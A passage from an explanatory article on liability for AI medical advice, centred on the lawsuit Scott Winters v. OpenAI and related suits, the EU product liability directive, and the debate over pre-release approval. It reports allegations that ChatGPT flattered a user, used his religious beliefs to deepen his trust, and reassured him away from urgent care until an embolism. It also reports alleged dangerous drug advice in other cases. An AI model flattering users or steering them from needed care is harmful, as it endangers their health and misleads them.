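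Compensation follows different rules, including the EU's new product liability directive, which expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. That would help a patient who can't inspect a model. But the directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product, so a company could argue that bad medical advice is also information.

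### Scott Winters's account

US courts now face similar questions. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), is dated 21 July and addressed to the Superior Court in San Francisco, a state court. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he filed it the next day. What follows is his side of the case, and no court has made findings on it.

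Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, the chatbot advised him to consult a professional. His lawyers allege that it gave this advice less often as he asked more personal questions and it planned his diet, supplement doses and recovery.

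On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later another forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to stand and had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent the chatbot a photo of the floor between him and his chair, and it explained how to get back but did not tell him to seek urgent care.

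When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, the chatbot praised his "calm, deliberate, and physiologically sound path to recovery". Later it told him that the threshold for a serious condition was another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned a tender groin shortly before the emergency, it called this "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing complaints. On 13 July he was taken to intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism, with large clots in both lungs.

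If the quoted messages are accurate and complete, the chatbot made the kind of triage error seen in the earlier tests. It identified symptoms that could be dangerous, found a harmless explanation for each, and kept to its first diagnosis. But the conversation ran to hundreds of messages over months, whereas most triage tests stop after one. The chatbot also retained information about his religious beliefs, and his lawyers allege that it used them to strengthen his trust, for example by calling a set of exercises "a form of worship".

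Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions or outcomes" oversimplifies a larger problem. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an April update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. It retired the model in February 2026.

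### What Winters would have to prove

Winters makes eight claims. Four allege defective design and inadequate warnings, each once under strict liability and once under negligence. Strict liability requires proof that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The other four allege unlicensed practice of medicine, unfair business practices, invasion of privacy by manipulating his thinking, and personal negligence by Altman. Winters says Altman took charge of safety testing before GPT-4o's release and cut it from months to days.

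Winters's lawyers first need the court to treat ChatGPT as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court applying California law ruled against two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. Both needed liver transplants, but the court held that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. OpenAI could argue the same about ChatGPT's answers. Winters has a reasonable response, because he objects to how the chatbot works as well as to what it wrote. Unlike a book, ChatGPT can remember a user's fears and adapt its reassurance to them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew a similar distinction in a case against Character.AI, letting product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and Character.AI reportedly settled with several families in January 2026,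 according to ArentFox Schiff.

Tech Justice Law argues that ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes was too weak, and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Yet there is little evidence that disclaimers make readers more careful. This lack of evidence weakens both the warning claim and any defence that relies on the notice, and makes the design of the product more important.

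His lawyers also rely on a California rule under which a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group it protects. They cite two statutes. One prohibits practising medicine without a licence, and the court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software writes a diagnosis. The other is section 4999.9, which took effect nearly six months after his embolism. Courts don't normally apply a new statute to earlier conduct, so this part of the claim looks weak.

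Causation may be the hardest issue. The complaint describes two ways the advice led to the injury. In the first, weeks in a recliner caused the clots, since immobility is a well-known risk. In the second, the clots were already there and the chatbot's reassurance delayed their discovery. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If they caused even the first spell, on 4 June, the disease began before the chatbot told him to stay in the chair, and his case depends more on the delay.

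OpenAI can point out that the paramedics also failed to find the clots, and that Winters's family and congregation urged him to see a doctor. Winters can reply that the chatbot argued against that advice. A California jury wouldn't have to choose one cause, because the chatbot's advice need only have been a substantial factor in the injury. Any share of the fault that was Winters's own would reduce his damages but not end the case. He also has better evidence than the doctors in the bromide case, who never saw the conversation. However, his lawyers selected the messages in the complaint, and the full record may look different.

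### The other cases

In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI and Altman in the same court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family alleges ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a herbal drug. The alleged recommendation came after Nelson told the chatbot that kratom had made him nauseous, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the company was continuously improving ChatGPT's safety.

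A third suit followed on 27 October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. These two cases concern drugs, so a court can compare a specific instruction with what the patient took. Winters's case is closer to triage and harder to prove, because the alleged harm came largely from his not seeking care.

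National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February order that coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT in the San Francisco court, mostly about psychological harm and suicide. ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has since joined them. Neither the court nor a jury has yet decided whether ChatGPT's health advice was defective, negligent or an unlicensed practice of medicine.

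### Should someone approve the advice before release?

Winters also asks the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help and refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. Ending the conversation could harm someone with chest pain, who first needs to be told to call an ambulance and may need to ask what to do while waiting. Winters also wants ChatGPT Health paused until independent auditors find it safe, which would amount to requiring approval before release for a product that has already been released.

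Supporters of requiring a regulator's approval before release can point to the weaknesses of the alternatives. A lawsuit comes after the injury and may take years, and patients can't reliably check the advice themselves. The company chooses its own tests and decides what to publish. Verily set limits for its symptom tool in advance, and the tool failed to meet two of them. Under an approval system, a company could not release a tool that failed to meet limits set by the regulator. A fault in one popular model can also reach millions of people before anyone notices a pattern, which makes the case for approval stronger.

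The main argument against requiring approval is delay. Companies replace their models every few months, and OpenAI revised ChatGPT Health within seven months of launching it. A slow review would keep patients on an older and possibly worse model. Pusateri warned that lawsuits like Winters's risk "getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools", and the same objection applies to approval. Many of those people would search the web, which nobody approves either, or use an open model on their own computer instead of going to a doctor.

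The two sides could settle part of their disagreement with evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model would prevent 1,000 dangerous delays in care each month, and a review would postpone its release by three months. Patients would then suffer 3,000 delays that the model would have prevented. If a serious hidden fault would cause 20,000 delays before the company found it, the review prevents more delays than it causes only if the chance that such a fault exists and the review catches it exceeds 15%. For a two-week review, the threshold is about 2.5%. The case for a review therefore depends on its speed and quality. The ChatGPT Health dispute gives some reason to doubt the quality, since the measured error rates depended heavily on the test's format, and a regulator that adopted a bad test would block safe products and approve dangerous ones.

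Opponents also ask what a regulator would approve. A general model can discuss chest pain, tax and poetry, and no one can test every possible medical conversation. This is a good objection to licensing whole models as medical devices, but a weaker one to reviewing a feature that a company builds for health, connects to medical records and advertises to patients. The FDA already lets device makers agree with it on a plan for future changes, so that an update within the plan needs no new application. A plan for a health chatbot could set a maximum rate of under-triage and require the company to rerun an independent set of cases for each new model.

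Such a review would still not cover ordinary ChatGPT, where even early users of ChatGPT Health held most of their health conversations. Requiring companies to report serious injuries and give outside researchers access to samples of conversations could cover ordinary ChatGPT without delaying any release. This would come too late for the first person harmed by a fault but could help protect later users.
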